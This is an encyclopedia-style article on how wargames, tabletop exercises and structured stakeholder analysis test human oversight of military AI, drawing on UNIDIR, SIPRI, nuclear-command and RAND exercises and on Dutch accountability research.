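# Wargames and empirical tests of human oversight in military AI

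## Human oversight of military AI and the ways to test it

Human oversight of military AI is how people direct, supervise, stop and review a military AI system before, during and after its use. Armed forces use AI to search intelligence for possible targets, recommend strikes, fly unmanned aircraft and guide missiles. The United States, the United Kingdom and NATO have each stated in writing that people must keep some role in decisions about the use of force. Wargames and experiments are among the few ways to find out, before a war, whether that role would have much effect on those decisions.

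Suppose a rule requires an officer to approve every strike that software proposes. She may have ten seconds to decide, see only a symbol on a map and a confidence score, or have got into the habit of pressing "yes" after two hundred sound recommendations. The armed force has complied with the rule in each case, and nobody could tell from the rule's text whether her approval did any good. Investigators and journalists can sometimes find out after an attack has gone wrong. To find out earlier, researchers have to put people in an artificial situation and watch what they do.

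The question has become more pressing. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting could outpace human checks, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon also plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Outsiders can see little of how oversight works in such programmes. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through its policy review.

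### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. The US Navy has deployed one such weapon, a rapid-fire gun called the Phalanx, on its ships since 1980 (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track. In this mode, it engages them faster than a human could.

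A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options, such as targets, and leaves a person to accept or reject them. The weapon used may be an ordinary one. An article on The Cove (2026), an Australian Army website for professional discussion, gives a hypothetical example. At 02:47, a model supplied by an allied force recommends a strike with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise it, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice. An allied intelligence cell, whose members the commander has never met, spent sixteen hours assembling the evidence. The commander makes the final decision, but its quality depends largely on earlier work in another headquarters and on the training of a model that the commander cannot fully audit.

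It helps to know where in an attack the software does its work. Military planners divide an attack into a targeting cycle, which has five steps here:

- Find: sensors or analysts detect something that may be a target.
- Fix and track: they establish its position and follow it.
- Target: a commander decides whether to attack it and with what. This is where the main legal tests apply. The commander must distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain (proportionality), and must take care to avoid such harm (precaution).
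- Engage: someone or something releases the weapon.
- Assess: analysts work out what the weapon hit and whether a second attack is necessary.

A decision-support system typically does its work in the first three steps. An autonomous weapon may carry out the first four without help.

### One strike under four forms of control

Discussions of oversight usually sort systems by how much a person has to do. The four options below range from full direct control to no control after launch. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research has used similar options in its tabletop exercises. An invented strike on a truck-mounted rocket launcher at the edge of a town shows how they differ.

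Under full direct control, people make every choice. An analyst spots the launcher in drone video and her team follows it. A commander and a legal officer weigh the likely harm to people nearby. A pilot aims and releases the bomb, and analysts study new images afterwards.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. For example, software might scan video, label a truck a rocket launcher and propose a strike to a commander. If the commander has doubts or doesn't respond, the strike does not go ahead.

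With a human on the loop, the system finds a target, such as a truck, selects it and starts the attack, while an operator watches on a screen and can cancel until the last moment. If the operator does nothing because he is busy, unsure or asleep, the weapon strikes, whereas a system with a human in the loop would not strike without his approval.

When a human is off the loop, nobody approves each attack or can stop it. Suppose a commander sends out a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target, with orders to attack rocket launchers inside a certain area for one hour. Jamming cuts the radio link, so nobody can call off the attack when the munition detects a truck, classifies it as a rocket launcher and dives. Only a later drone flight will show whether the truck carried rockets or drainpipes.

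Several of these labels can apply to one strike, as when software searches unsupervised and a commander approves each launch. The label also depends on which process is being described. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control. She is in the loop for driving, because she steers and decides when to switch the system on, but only on the loop for keeping a distance from the car in front.

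DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, and Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons, both want the Pentagon to drop terms like "in the loop", but they disagree about what should replace them. DiNapoli objects that "in the loop" sets no minimum quality of oversight, since it covers both an attentive expert and a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. He argues for meaningful human control, a contested standard that requires people to have enough time, information and power for their control over force to be real. Horowitz locates human judgement mainly before launch. He thinks a missile that searches for its own target beyond radio contact still involves an accountable human decision, because a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has fired the missile.

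The loop labels are still useful for designing a test, within limits. They describe who has to act for force to be used, which an experimenter can set precisely and vary. The experimenter then has to test whether the person in that position contributes anything.

### Intervention, judgement and accountability

Three different things can go wrong with oversight, and a study that examines one of them may reveal nothing about the others.

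The most basic question about human oversight is whether the person can intervene at all. The US Army's C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, has a human operator who certifies the target. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who described the job as pressing a button to authorise the weapon to track and destroy the projectile, at close to the limit of human reaction time. Some critics conclude that people in this position are out of the loop, regardless of their official role. Testers can check fairly directly how many seconds the operator has, whether the warning is visible, whether the stop control works, and what happens when the radio link fails.

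A person with plenty of time and a working button may still judge badly. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion means rejecting advice that is good enough to follow. Experimenters have developed ways to measure automation bias, which they need because rejection rates reveal very little about judgement. Suppose software recommends 100 strikes and 90 of the recommendations are right. One officer rejects exactly the ten wrong ones. Another rejects ten at random, and so on average throws out nine sound recommendations, catches one bad one and lets nine bad strikes go ahead. An armed force that reports only how often its officers overrule the software would report the same figure for both. To assess their judgement, one must know which recommendations were wrong, which is easy in a laboratory but often impossible in a war.

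Accountability is the duty of a person or body to explain its conduct to a forum that can judge it and impose consequences. The forum might be a court martial, a parliamentary committee or a commission of inquiry. Accountability can fail because nobody is held responsible or because the wrong person is. DiNapoli gives an example from navigation. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The first Navy investigation blamed the crew, and the Navy later charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody responsible for developing or installing it faced any known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator who absorbs such blame a "moral crumple zone". Accountability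 is harder to test than reaction time, because few exercises last long enough to include an inquiry. Researchers can, however, ask participants who would have to answer for a bad strike, and check whether the records would let an investigator reconstruct it.

A person can have one of these without the rest. An operator may see that a strike is a mistake but be unable to stop it, or may have a working veto and never use it. A commander may be fully legally accountable for a recommendation that she had no realistic chance of checking. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom DiNapoli cites, holds that a decision to kill is legitimate only if a trained, well-informed human is accountable for it and has had enough time to deliberate.

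### What the official standards require

The American standard is the best documented. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz points out that the directive does not contain the words "human in the loop" and that its drafters left them out on purpose, though officials and commentators often describe it as requiring one. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since the United States committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human in the loop for decisions to use them.

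The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a US government paper of August 2018, which calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of judgement suits every case. A researcher therefore cannot run a pass-or-fail test against it. Other parts of the directive are specific enough to check in a trial. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the state of the system and find clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise break off or ask for new input. The department also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt.

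The directive also has gaps. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding, but the department exempts several classes from this extra review. One exempt class is operator-supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx, that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attack. The directive also covers only weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets appears to fall outside it, even though such software may influence who is killed as much as any missile seeker does. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the chain of targeting software as a weapon system.

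In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump also ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action, which covers intervention but not the quality of judgement. The president placed responsibility for AI within the military chain of command and gave outside regulators no role, as Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. This meets the definition of accountability above only if superiors act as a forum that is willing to judge.

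*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a June draft from the Senate Armed Services Committee that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define part of its meaning. Systems would have to permit supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. If this became law, researchers would have much firmer criteria to test against. However, the draft's passage was uncertain, and the House version deferred more to the Pentagon.

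The November 2024 version of Joint Service Publication 936, the United Kingdom's rule book for military AI, calls for "appropriate human oversight". According to The Cove, the wider British policy also refers to meaningful human control, achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, require appropriate judgement and care together with clear human responsibility. In The Cove's account, these formulas rest on the same law of armed conflict but imply different procedures, training and records. The differences matter in a coalition because an Australian commander who uses an ally's targeting tool in practice works to whatever standard the ally has built into it.

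A UN group of governmental experts in Geneva has been discussing lethal autonomous weapons, and its members disagree over the phrase "meaningful human control". Forty-two states endorsed it in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia did not sign, and Horowitz writes that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. DiNapoli replies that the Pentagon already applies such a standard in effect, though in scattered pieces. A growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want international regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Campaigners doubt that national policy will be enough. The AI company Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens, and the Pentagon rejected those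 limits in February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats that decision as a sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

None of these standards sets a numerical value for the minimum decision time, the acceptable error rate or the required level of understanding. Researchers who test oversight have to choose such measures themselves, and their choice affects their results.

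### The parts of a wargame and its relatives

A wargame is a simulated conflict, without real forces, in which human players make decisions and face their consequences. The modern form comes from Prussia, where the officer Georg von Reisswitz presented his Kriegsspiel ("wargame") to the king and the General Staff in 1824. Players wrote orders, and an umpire moved the pieces on an accurate map, rolled dice for losses and hid what a real commander could not have seen. Other countries adopted the method after Prussia defeated France in the war of 1870–71, a victory many observers credited to wargaming.

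Professional games still share a basic structure. The scenario sets out the political situation, the forces and what each side knows. Players take roles, such as commander, legal adviser or enemy general. They make moves, which may be written orders, choices from a list or plans a team has debated. Adjudication determines the results of those moves, using rules, an umpire or software. In the debrief, players explain what they were trying to do and why.

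A designer could turn this into a study of oversight by giving the commander in the invented strike a decision-support system that is sometimes wrong. Her moves would show whether she follows it, and the debrief would help to show whether she had noticed anything wrong. Adjudication needs particular care because the umpire's own beliefs about AI can affect the results unnoticed. If the umpire rules early on that the software mistook a school bus for a launcher, the players will distrust it for the rest of the day. If the umpire never lets it fail, they may learn to approve everything. Prussian officers argued over how much to leave to the umpire's judgment. Reisswitz supplied tables and dice to determine outcomes. In 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed relying on the umpire's experience instead, which made games faster and more flexible but also more dependent on one person's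 competence and fairness.

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants decide what they would do in a written scenario, usually with no opposing side that reacts to their decisions. It is inexpensive and good at drawing out reasons and disagreements, but participants don't face the consequences of their choices. In a computer simulation, software plays out the conflict without human players. Analysts can repeat it thousands of times and vary every setting, but they learn about the model's assumptions and observe no human judgement. (A game in which language models take all the roles is also a simulation by the definition above, although researchers commonly call it a wargame.) A laboratory experiment gives many individuals the same narrow task, such as accepting or rejecting a series of target labels, and randomly varies one feature, called the treatment, between groups.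 Because chance alone decides who receives the treatment, any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from it. The drawback is that participants work at a screen, with no staff, enemy or campaign to consider.

Researchers also combine these forms. Some run a wargame many times and randomly assign half the teams a different kind of AI system or a different rule for its use. Others use value deliberation, a structured procedure in which stakeholders rank options, discuss the values at stake and rank the options again. The researchers then measure how the rankings changed.

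All of these designs raise the problem of external validity, the degree to which a result holds for real people, systems and situations outside the study. Players in a game know that nobody will die, have usually slept, and are not under fire. Playing the game can also change how they act later. An officer who regrets approving a bad strike in the game may check the next recommendation more carefully in the field, and this training effect makes the game a worse predictor of the officer's behavior.

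## Tabletop exercises with military, legal and technical experts

Between September 2020 and June 2021, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran six tabletop exercises on human control of weapons, each covering one region. In total, 198 experts from 75 countries took part. Governments nominated some of the experts and UNIDIR invited the rest. The group included experts from the United States, Russia, Ukraine and India, but none from China, Israel or Turkey, which all build armed drones.

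Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014. Most agreed that a person should have more than a last-second chance to abort an attack, but they could not agree on what that meant in practice. Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021), in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explain that UNIDIR wanted to move the debate from abstract principles to particular attacks. The exercises examined the technical, military and legal consequences of giving a weapon autonomy at different points in an attack, and which circumstances make human control more necessary.

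### The iceberg model

The exercises used the "iceberg" model from Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's (2020) infographic, *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*. The visible tip represents the attack, and the submerged part represents the earlier decisions that shape it, such as the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may fire), target vetting and approval, the choice of weapon and the estimate of harm to civilians. Decisions at each level constrain those at the next, so a lawful attack is never arbitrary, even when events move fast.

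In the hypothetical strike on a rocket launcher at the edge of a town, a headquarters would have put launchers on its target list long before the pilot took off, and a planner would have chosen a small bomb because of the houses nearby. Most of the human judgement in the attack would therefore come from people other than the pilot. The pilot also relies on the planner's information, so if the planner's map shows an empty warehouse where forty families now live, the pilot can kill them while following every rule.

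After a trial run, UNIDIR narrowed the exercise to the five steps of the targeting cycle, from finding a target to assessing the damage, so that participants would have time for detail. The organisers wrote in 2021 that they were developing a second set of exercises on the parts left out. It is unclear whether UNIDIR ever held them.

### Four scenarios and four levels of control

Participants worked through four scenarios, all set on land in a war between two states. Five things varied between them:

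- whether the target was fixed or mobile
- whether there were people in it
- whether the attackers knew its location
- whether the risk of civilian casualties was low or high
- whether the risk of damage to civilian or dual-use infrastructure was low or high

The scenarios varied five features with two options each, which allows 32 combinations, but the exercise used four, so it is hard to tell which feature influenced the experts. If they want tighter control over an attack on a moving vehicle in a crowded street than over one on an empty bunker in a field, the reason might be the movement, the crowd or both. UNIDIR asked them to rate how much each factor had influenced their decisions, but people do not always judge their own reasons correctly.

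For each step, every expert picked the most suitable of the four levels of control described earlier, from full direct control to human off the loop. They did this once in general terms, so that people without a military background could get used to the steps, and then again for each scenario. Engineers judged suitability by what AI could do at the time or in the near future, officers by what would bring a military advantage, and lawyers by what the law would allow.

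The table shows where opinion tended to settle.

| Step | Engineers | Officers | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find, fix and track | On or off the loop | On or off the loop | In the loop where the risk to civilians was higher |
| Target, higher risk to civilians | Open to in the loop | Open to in the loop | Mostly full direct control |
| Target, lower risk | Open to looser control | Open to looser control | Open to looser control |
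| Engage | Strictest control in most scenarios | Strictest control in most scenarios | Strictest control in most scenarios |
| Assess | Full direct control or in the loop | Spread over in, on and off the loop | Full direct control or in the loop |

The engineers sided with the officers on finding and tracking targets, but with the lawyers on assessing the results. Assessment is important even though it comes last, because it includes deciding whether to attack again.

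The engage step was an exception when the attackers knew where the target was and there was little or no risk to civilians. Answers then split almost evenly among all four levels, so roughly a quarter were for leaving the weapon unsupervised when it fired.

The experts did not reach a consensus, and no scenario produced a clear case for permitting or forbidding autonomy throughout. Few experts chose either full direct control or no supervision across the steps, and most preferred something in between. They may have had good reasons, but people who are unsure often choose a middle option from an ordered list, and this list had an obvious extreme at each end. A designer could check for this by, for instance, splitting "on the loop" into two options, one that gives the supervisor sixty seconds to cancel and another that gives two seconds. If experts chose both equally often, they would probably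 be avoiding the ends of the scale rather than asking for real supervision.

Averages across the professions need similar care, because the professions were answering different questions. For one step, the lawyers might allow only a human in the loop, while the engineers think on the loop is feasible and the officers would like off the loop. The average answer would be on the loop, which the lawyers consider illegal. A weapon has to be feasible, useful and lawful at once, and an average answer can fail one of these requirements.

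### Five steps, 1,024 configurations

Experts also pointed out that the right level of control at one step depends on the levels at the other steps. A commander who has confirmed a target herself may be content to let the weapon finish the attack. If software picked the target, she will probably want to approve the release.

Judging whole configurations therefore makes more sense than judging single steps. Four levels at each of five steps give 1,024 (4⁵) configurations per scenario, or 4,096 across the four scenarios. Even if each of the 198 experts had favoured a different configuration for a given scenario, more than 800 would have had no supporter.

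UNIDIR asked for scores at each step and reported them by step. Such totals can hide whether experts want a person to approve the attack at some point. For example, ten experts might score only two steps, target and engage. Five want a human in the loop at the target step and off the loop at the engage step, because they think the choice of target is the decision that matters. The other five want the reverse, because they think the release of the weapon matters. All ten insist that a person approve the attack at one of the steps. If five experts instead wanted a human in the loop at both steps and five wanted nobody at either, the totals would still be five for "in" and five for "off" at each step, but half the group would accept an attack that nobody approves.

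An expert's five choices for a scenario make up a complete configuration, so the original score sheets might show which configurations people favoured. UNIDIR published only general trends, because Persi Paoli and colleagues used the scores to start discussions and did not intend to collect statistically significant data. A future exercise could easily record these preferences by describing six or eight complete configurations and asking participants to rank them.

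### Whether the main conclusion follows

UNIDIR concluded that systems which carry out every step of the targeting cycle without human control or supervision are not feasible, desirable or lawful. It also concluded that systems with autonomy in selected tasks might be feasible, desirable and lawful, depending on the circumstances and on whether there are suitable operational and legal rules.

Read literally, the first conclusion rules out only one of the 1,024 configurations, the one with people off the loop at all five steps. It doesn't rule out the jammed loitering munition described earlier, because people assess the result of that attack. The second conclusion covers the other 1,022 configurations with any autonomy and gives no basis for choosing among them.

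The scores give only weak support even to this narrow ban. Few experts chose the off-the-loop option across the steps, but few chose full direct control either, and UNIDIR did not conclude from this that armed forces should stop carrying out attacks by hand. The organisers also wrote that their scenarios did not represent every situation and that they did not aim to list permissible uses. All four scenarios were on land, and experts might have answered differently about a weapon that hunts submarines far from shipping lanes, where radio barely reaches and few civilians are at risk.

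The claim about feasibility is probably the most outdated. The engineers thought AI was brittle, meaning it failed when conditions differed even slightly from those it was built for. They judged this in 2020 and 2021, and the exercise assumed that technology would advance only incrementally over the following five to ten years. The claim was doubtful even then for simple tasks, because the Phalanx gun could already go from detection to firing by itself in its automatic mode, though under a crew's supervision.

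The claim about desirability rests on the officers' view that armed forces have no incentive to deploy a weapon they don't understand or can't limit. That is plausible for a cautious force in peacetime, but a force that is losing a war may think differently. Persi Paoli and colleagues do not rule out that reckless actors will put brittle AI into critical roles as soon as they can.

The lawyers accepted that people could remain legally responsible for an attack if they only approved it or could veto it, but they assumed that operators could always reach the weapon. If communications failed, they wanted technical and military measures to prevent the system from doing anything unlawful. In battle the link will often fail. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that planners adapt roads to help self-driving cars, whereas enemies facing autonomous weapons jam signals, feed sensors false data and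 hide. Once jamming cuts the link, a human on the loop can no longer intervene, although nobody chose that level of control. Some of the officers thought that the ability to fight without a link was an important advantage of autonomy, while others worried that commanders would no longer know what the weapon was doing or be able to stop it.

UNIDIR also excluded AI software used for planning. If such software nominated a building as a target and a pilot later identified it, aimed and released the bomb by hand, the attack would count as under direct control at every step. The exercises therefore provide little evidence about decision-support systems, and a good score would not show that people, rather than software, had chosen the target.

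### An exercise without a radio link

A later exercise, held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in January 2024, went without the communications that UNIDIR had assumed. SIPRI gathered 25 military lawyers and government advisers, along with experts from universities, civil society and the Red Cross, to assess two fictional loitering munitions that nobody could supervise or recall after launch.

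The first, Alpha-100, searched for enemy tanks for up to two hours and identified them correctly 85 per cent of the time in clear conditions. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) reports that most participants tolerated it in areas without civilians. Their main reason was that a tank is by nature a military target and will still be one after two hours, so a person can make the legal judgement before launch.

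People had still chosen the type of target, the place and the time limit, so this result is compatible with UNIDIR's first conclusion if such choices count as human control. In that case, a weapon can be under human control even with people off the loop for the whole attack, which is close to Horowitz's view that human judgement belongs mainly before launch. Otherwise, most of SIPRI's participants tolerated an uncontrolled weapon. UNIDIR's exercises could not settle whether these choices count as control, because they left out the decisions made before the attack.

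Opinions in Stockholm varied, though. Many participants also thought that control means being able to cancel an attack until the last minute, and some would have made exceptions only for targets such as a large, stationary military installation far from civilians. Bruun gives few head counts, so it is hard to tell how many of them also tolerated the anti-tank weapon.

The participants' answers varied considerably with the scenario. When the targets were pick-up trucks in military use and civilians might be nearby, more than half said nobody should ever build or use an autonomous weapon for this purpose. They split evenly over the second munition, Beta-100, when its targets were soldiers in trenches. All rejected a version that picked out civilians who had joined the fighting, based on whether they carried a weapon and had an "offensive posture". Machine learning raised Alpha-100's accuracy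 from 85 to 95 per cent, but about half considered it unacceptable because users could no longer understand how the weapon identified its targets.

Bruun found a rough pattern in these answers. Participants often accepted unpredictability in the target, the surroundings or the software if the other two were predictable. When two or more were unpredictable, most participants thought the combination problematic or impermissible. This pattern could not have been found by scoring each step separately, because it depends on how the factors combine.

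Most participants were lawyers, which affected what they discussed. Several said that ethical reasons would stop them from using a weapon that might be legal, but they did not explain those reasons. Philosophers, or people who had lived through drone attacks, would probably have spent longer on them.

### The case for shared fact-finding

These exercises are weak tests of human oversight because nobody in them has to oversee anything. An expert who says that an operator should watch the screen and veto bad strikes is giving an opinion, and may be quite wrong about how well a tired operator would do it.

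Tabletop exercises are more useful for helping participants establish together what they disagree about. Earlier SIPRI research had found that states struggle to name limits on autonomous weapons in the abstract, because the limits depend on the weapon and where it is used. A scenario specifies both, which helps stop diplomats from arguing about different weapons without realising it, such as a missile-defence gun and a drone that hunts people. UNIDIR also counted the exchange of knowledge between professions as a result. That exchange has some value in a negotiation where, as Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) note in their *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, many states still have no national position.

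Exercises can also show which disagreements are not really about AI. The compendium describes a UNIDIR study from 2024 and 2025 that found many differences over autonomous weapons come from much older disputes about how to interpret the law of war. Better data on how the weapons perform won't settle those disputes. Risk to civilians, knowledge of the target's location and the state of the radio link all affected what experts in the discussions thought acceptable, so a study of real operators might start by varying these factors.

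The compendium is UNIDIR's main follow-up to the 2021 exercises. It contains 29 scenarios for a war between two fictional states (ten on land, eleven at sea and eight in the air) and a further set for a conflict between one of the states and an armed group. Each scenario describes a military problem, then lists possible uses of an autonomous weapon without ranking them. A facilitator can change conditions such as the quality of intelligence or the presence of civilians, and then ask participants to reconsider their conclusions. The facilitator can also make the radio link fail halfway through a scenario, whereas the earlier exercises assumed that communications worked.

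The scenarios deliberately leave out rules of engagement, military doctrine and particular weapons. Each country can add its own in private, which restores some of the missing context. But the scenarios begin when the use of force is already close, so they can't replace an exercise on how planners choose targets. The compendium also suggests a simpler way to describe control, in which each of three functions (identifying, selecting and engaging a target) gets one of three loop labels. This gives 27 configurations, few enough for a group to work through one by one.

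The facilitator has a large influence on the discussion, somewhat as an umpire does in a wargame. A facilitator who asks "What safeguards would make this weapon acceptable?" assumes that some would. Bruun warns that discussing limits on a weapon can also make it seem normal to people who might otherwise have rejected it. The compendium tells facilitators not to steer participants towards a conclusion, and to record which facts belong to the original scenario and which someone added during the exercise. It supplies legal questions but no answers, so an organiser can't use it to score whether participants got the law right. To tell whether the discussion changed anyone's mind, an organiser would need to ask for opinions before and after it, as in value deliberation.

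### AI in nuclear command

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has used tabletop exercises to study the kind of software that UNIDIR left out. The exercises dealt with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold a launch. An NC3 system must always work when the proper authority gives an order and must never release a weapon without one. AI could make either failure more or less likely.

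*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the institute's first exercise, in which players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. They first decided whether to adopt AI, then faced an adversary who was also adopting it. Later rounds introduced software that merged many data streams, software that advised on decisions, an attack on that software, and finally tools for choosing targets.

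Players trusted human advice more than machine advice. Some argued that officials have learned how much to doubt a human intelligence report, but not how much to doubt an algorithm's output. Others replied that people probably overrate human intelligence reports too. The players also feared that an enemy might corrupt the data, causing leaders to misjudge when to trust the software.

The players may have had good reason for what looks like algorithm aversion. They complained that they lacked full accuracy figures for the tools, and without those figures nobody can say whether they trusted the software too little. The order of the rounds may also have mattered, since players encountered the targeting tools just after an attack on their decision software. Wehsener and colleagues did not measure the size of the confidence gap and suggest that others do so.

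The exercise was better at exposing confusion. Engineers used "explainability" for technical methods that help people understand how a model reached its output, while policymakers often meant that an expert could come into the room and explain it to them. A minister could ask for an explainable system and receive one that satisfied the engineers but that the minister still could not understand. Wehsener and colleagues think the results would have been very different without the AI researchers, who knew what to ask, and real crisis meetings may not include such researchers.

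Players also judged tools by their purpose. They had few objections to software for reducing casualties, but a program that estimated the risk of escalation was far more controversial. Some were willing to leave AI running during a crisis to test it, but not to use its output. Leaders probably couldn't keep to this, because a president who has seen a warning that an attack is likely can't easily ignore it just because the software is still being tested.

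The institute held a larger exercise in Washington in April 2025, where more than 60 officials, engineers and representatives of civil society examined strategic warning, targeting and decision support in four imaginary worlds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) calls these worlds the AI Stability Zone, AI Arms Race, Human Controlled Stability and Asymmetric Instability. It describes the first as a world where countries use more and more AI in nuclear command, but under a complex framework of international norms. Because the worlds differed in the amount of AI, its governance and the degree of human oversight, comparing any two could not isolate the effect of oversight.

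The organisers chose imaginary futures partly to avoid classified information. This let serving officers talk to staff from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir, but it also meant that nobody tested a real system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) quotes its chief executive, Philip Reiner, as saying that the people who run nuclear command systems distrust the quality of the data and are reluctant to add powerful new tools. He nevertheless thought AI was likely to enter many parts of those systems over time, including warning and planning. If he is right, the United States could keep its promise of a human in the loop for nuclear decisions while software increasingly shaped what that person saw.

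*Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) cites the institute's work as useful but distinguishes it from experimental wargaming, in which researchers run a simplified game many times and vary one feature. A tabletop exercise held once has no comparison group, so if its players distrust a machine, researchers can't tell whether they would have distrusted a human adviser with the same message just as much.

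### The "Day After" format

Tabletop exercises can ask participants to act as well as give opinions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe, a research organisation, ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France in the "Day After" format. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a crisis with two turns. In the first, criminals used a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The government had some influence over the model's developer because it had funded the company. In the second, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards, in a form that was harder to monitor, and the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer was no longer much help.

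The crisis was civilian, but the exercise exposed practical weaknesses that an opinion survey could miss. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them.

A similar exercise could test accountability for military AI, which UNIDIR's five steps do not cover. In the first turn, players would approve the rules for a targeting system. In the second, they would learn that a strike under those rules had killed a family, and would have to tell a parliamentary inquiry who had approved the strike and on what evidence. If they had not asked for records in the first turn, they would have little evidence to give the inquiry.

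## Structured analysis of stakeholders' values and duties

Before anyone uses a weapon, researchers can use structured analysis to work out who has a duty to control it, keep records and answer for mistakes. They list who is supposed to control what, look for duties that nobody holds, and ask the people involved which values should guide the weapon's design and use.

The most detailed example comes from the Netherlands. Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum proposed a framework for "comprehensive human oversight" in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). They thought the debate about meaningful human control had concentrated on one operator and one machine and neglected the institutions around them. Verdiesen developed the framework further in a doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), which the Royal Netherlands Army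 supported.

### A grid of duties

The framework is a grid. Its rows are three layers: the technical layer (the weapon and its software), the socio-technical layer (the people who use the weapon and how they interact with it) and the governance layer (the institutions that supervise those people). Its columns are the phases before, during and after deployment. Each of the nine cells should contain some means of control. Verdiesen filled them with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces use for ordinary weapons.

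| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process | Report to parliament, sometimes a second review five years later |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, command relationships, area of responsibility | Forward air controller, who directs the release of weapons | After-action report, which goes through the military police to public prosecutors |
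| Technical | Weapon control status, which sets the level of control over a weapon | Guidance of some missiles in flight | Battle damage assessment |

The grid includes much that UNIDIR's scored exercises left out, such as the political mandate and the report to prosecutors. It also shows how the cells depend on each other. The mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which determine the options for controlling a weapon. After an attack, the damage assessment goes into the after-action report, which should inform the later review. As a result, parliament probably won't learn who was in a truck that was hit if the analysts never found out.

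Even for ordinary weapons, lessons from the review seldom reach the next mandate, possibly because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while each country conducts its own review.

### Where accountability can fail

An autonomous weapon leaves two gaps in the middle column. In the socio-technical layer, people set the weapon's goal before launch, but it chooses its own actions afterwards, so the forward air controller can no longer direct them. In the governance layer, the targeting process still operates, but the armed forces run it themselves and no independent body monitors the weapon in use. Verdiesen argues that this weakens the later review, because the reviewers have no independent way to confirm what happened.

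The first gap arises partly because the thesis uses a definition from two Dutch advisory bodies, under which nobody can stop an autonomous weapon's attack after launch. The crew of a Phalanx gun can stop its attack, so that cell of the grid would not be empty for their ship. But the thesis also expresses doubt that people can supervise fast, complex weapons effectively even when they can intervene, and a grid can't resolve that doubt.

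The second gap is hard to close because an outside monitor would need access to secret intelligence and might have only seconds to object. A log that the armed force can't alter and that an outside body reads later might be more practical, although it would not stop a bad strike.

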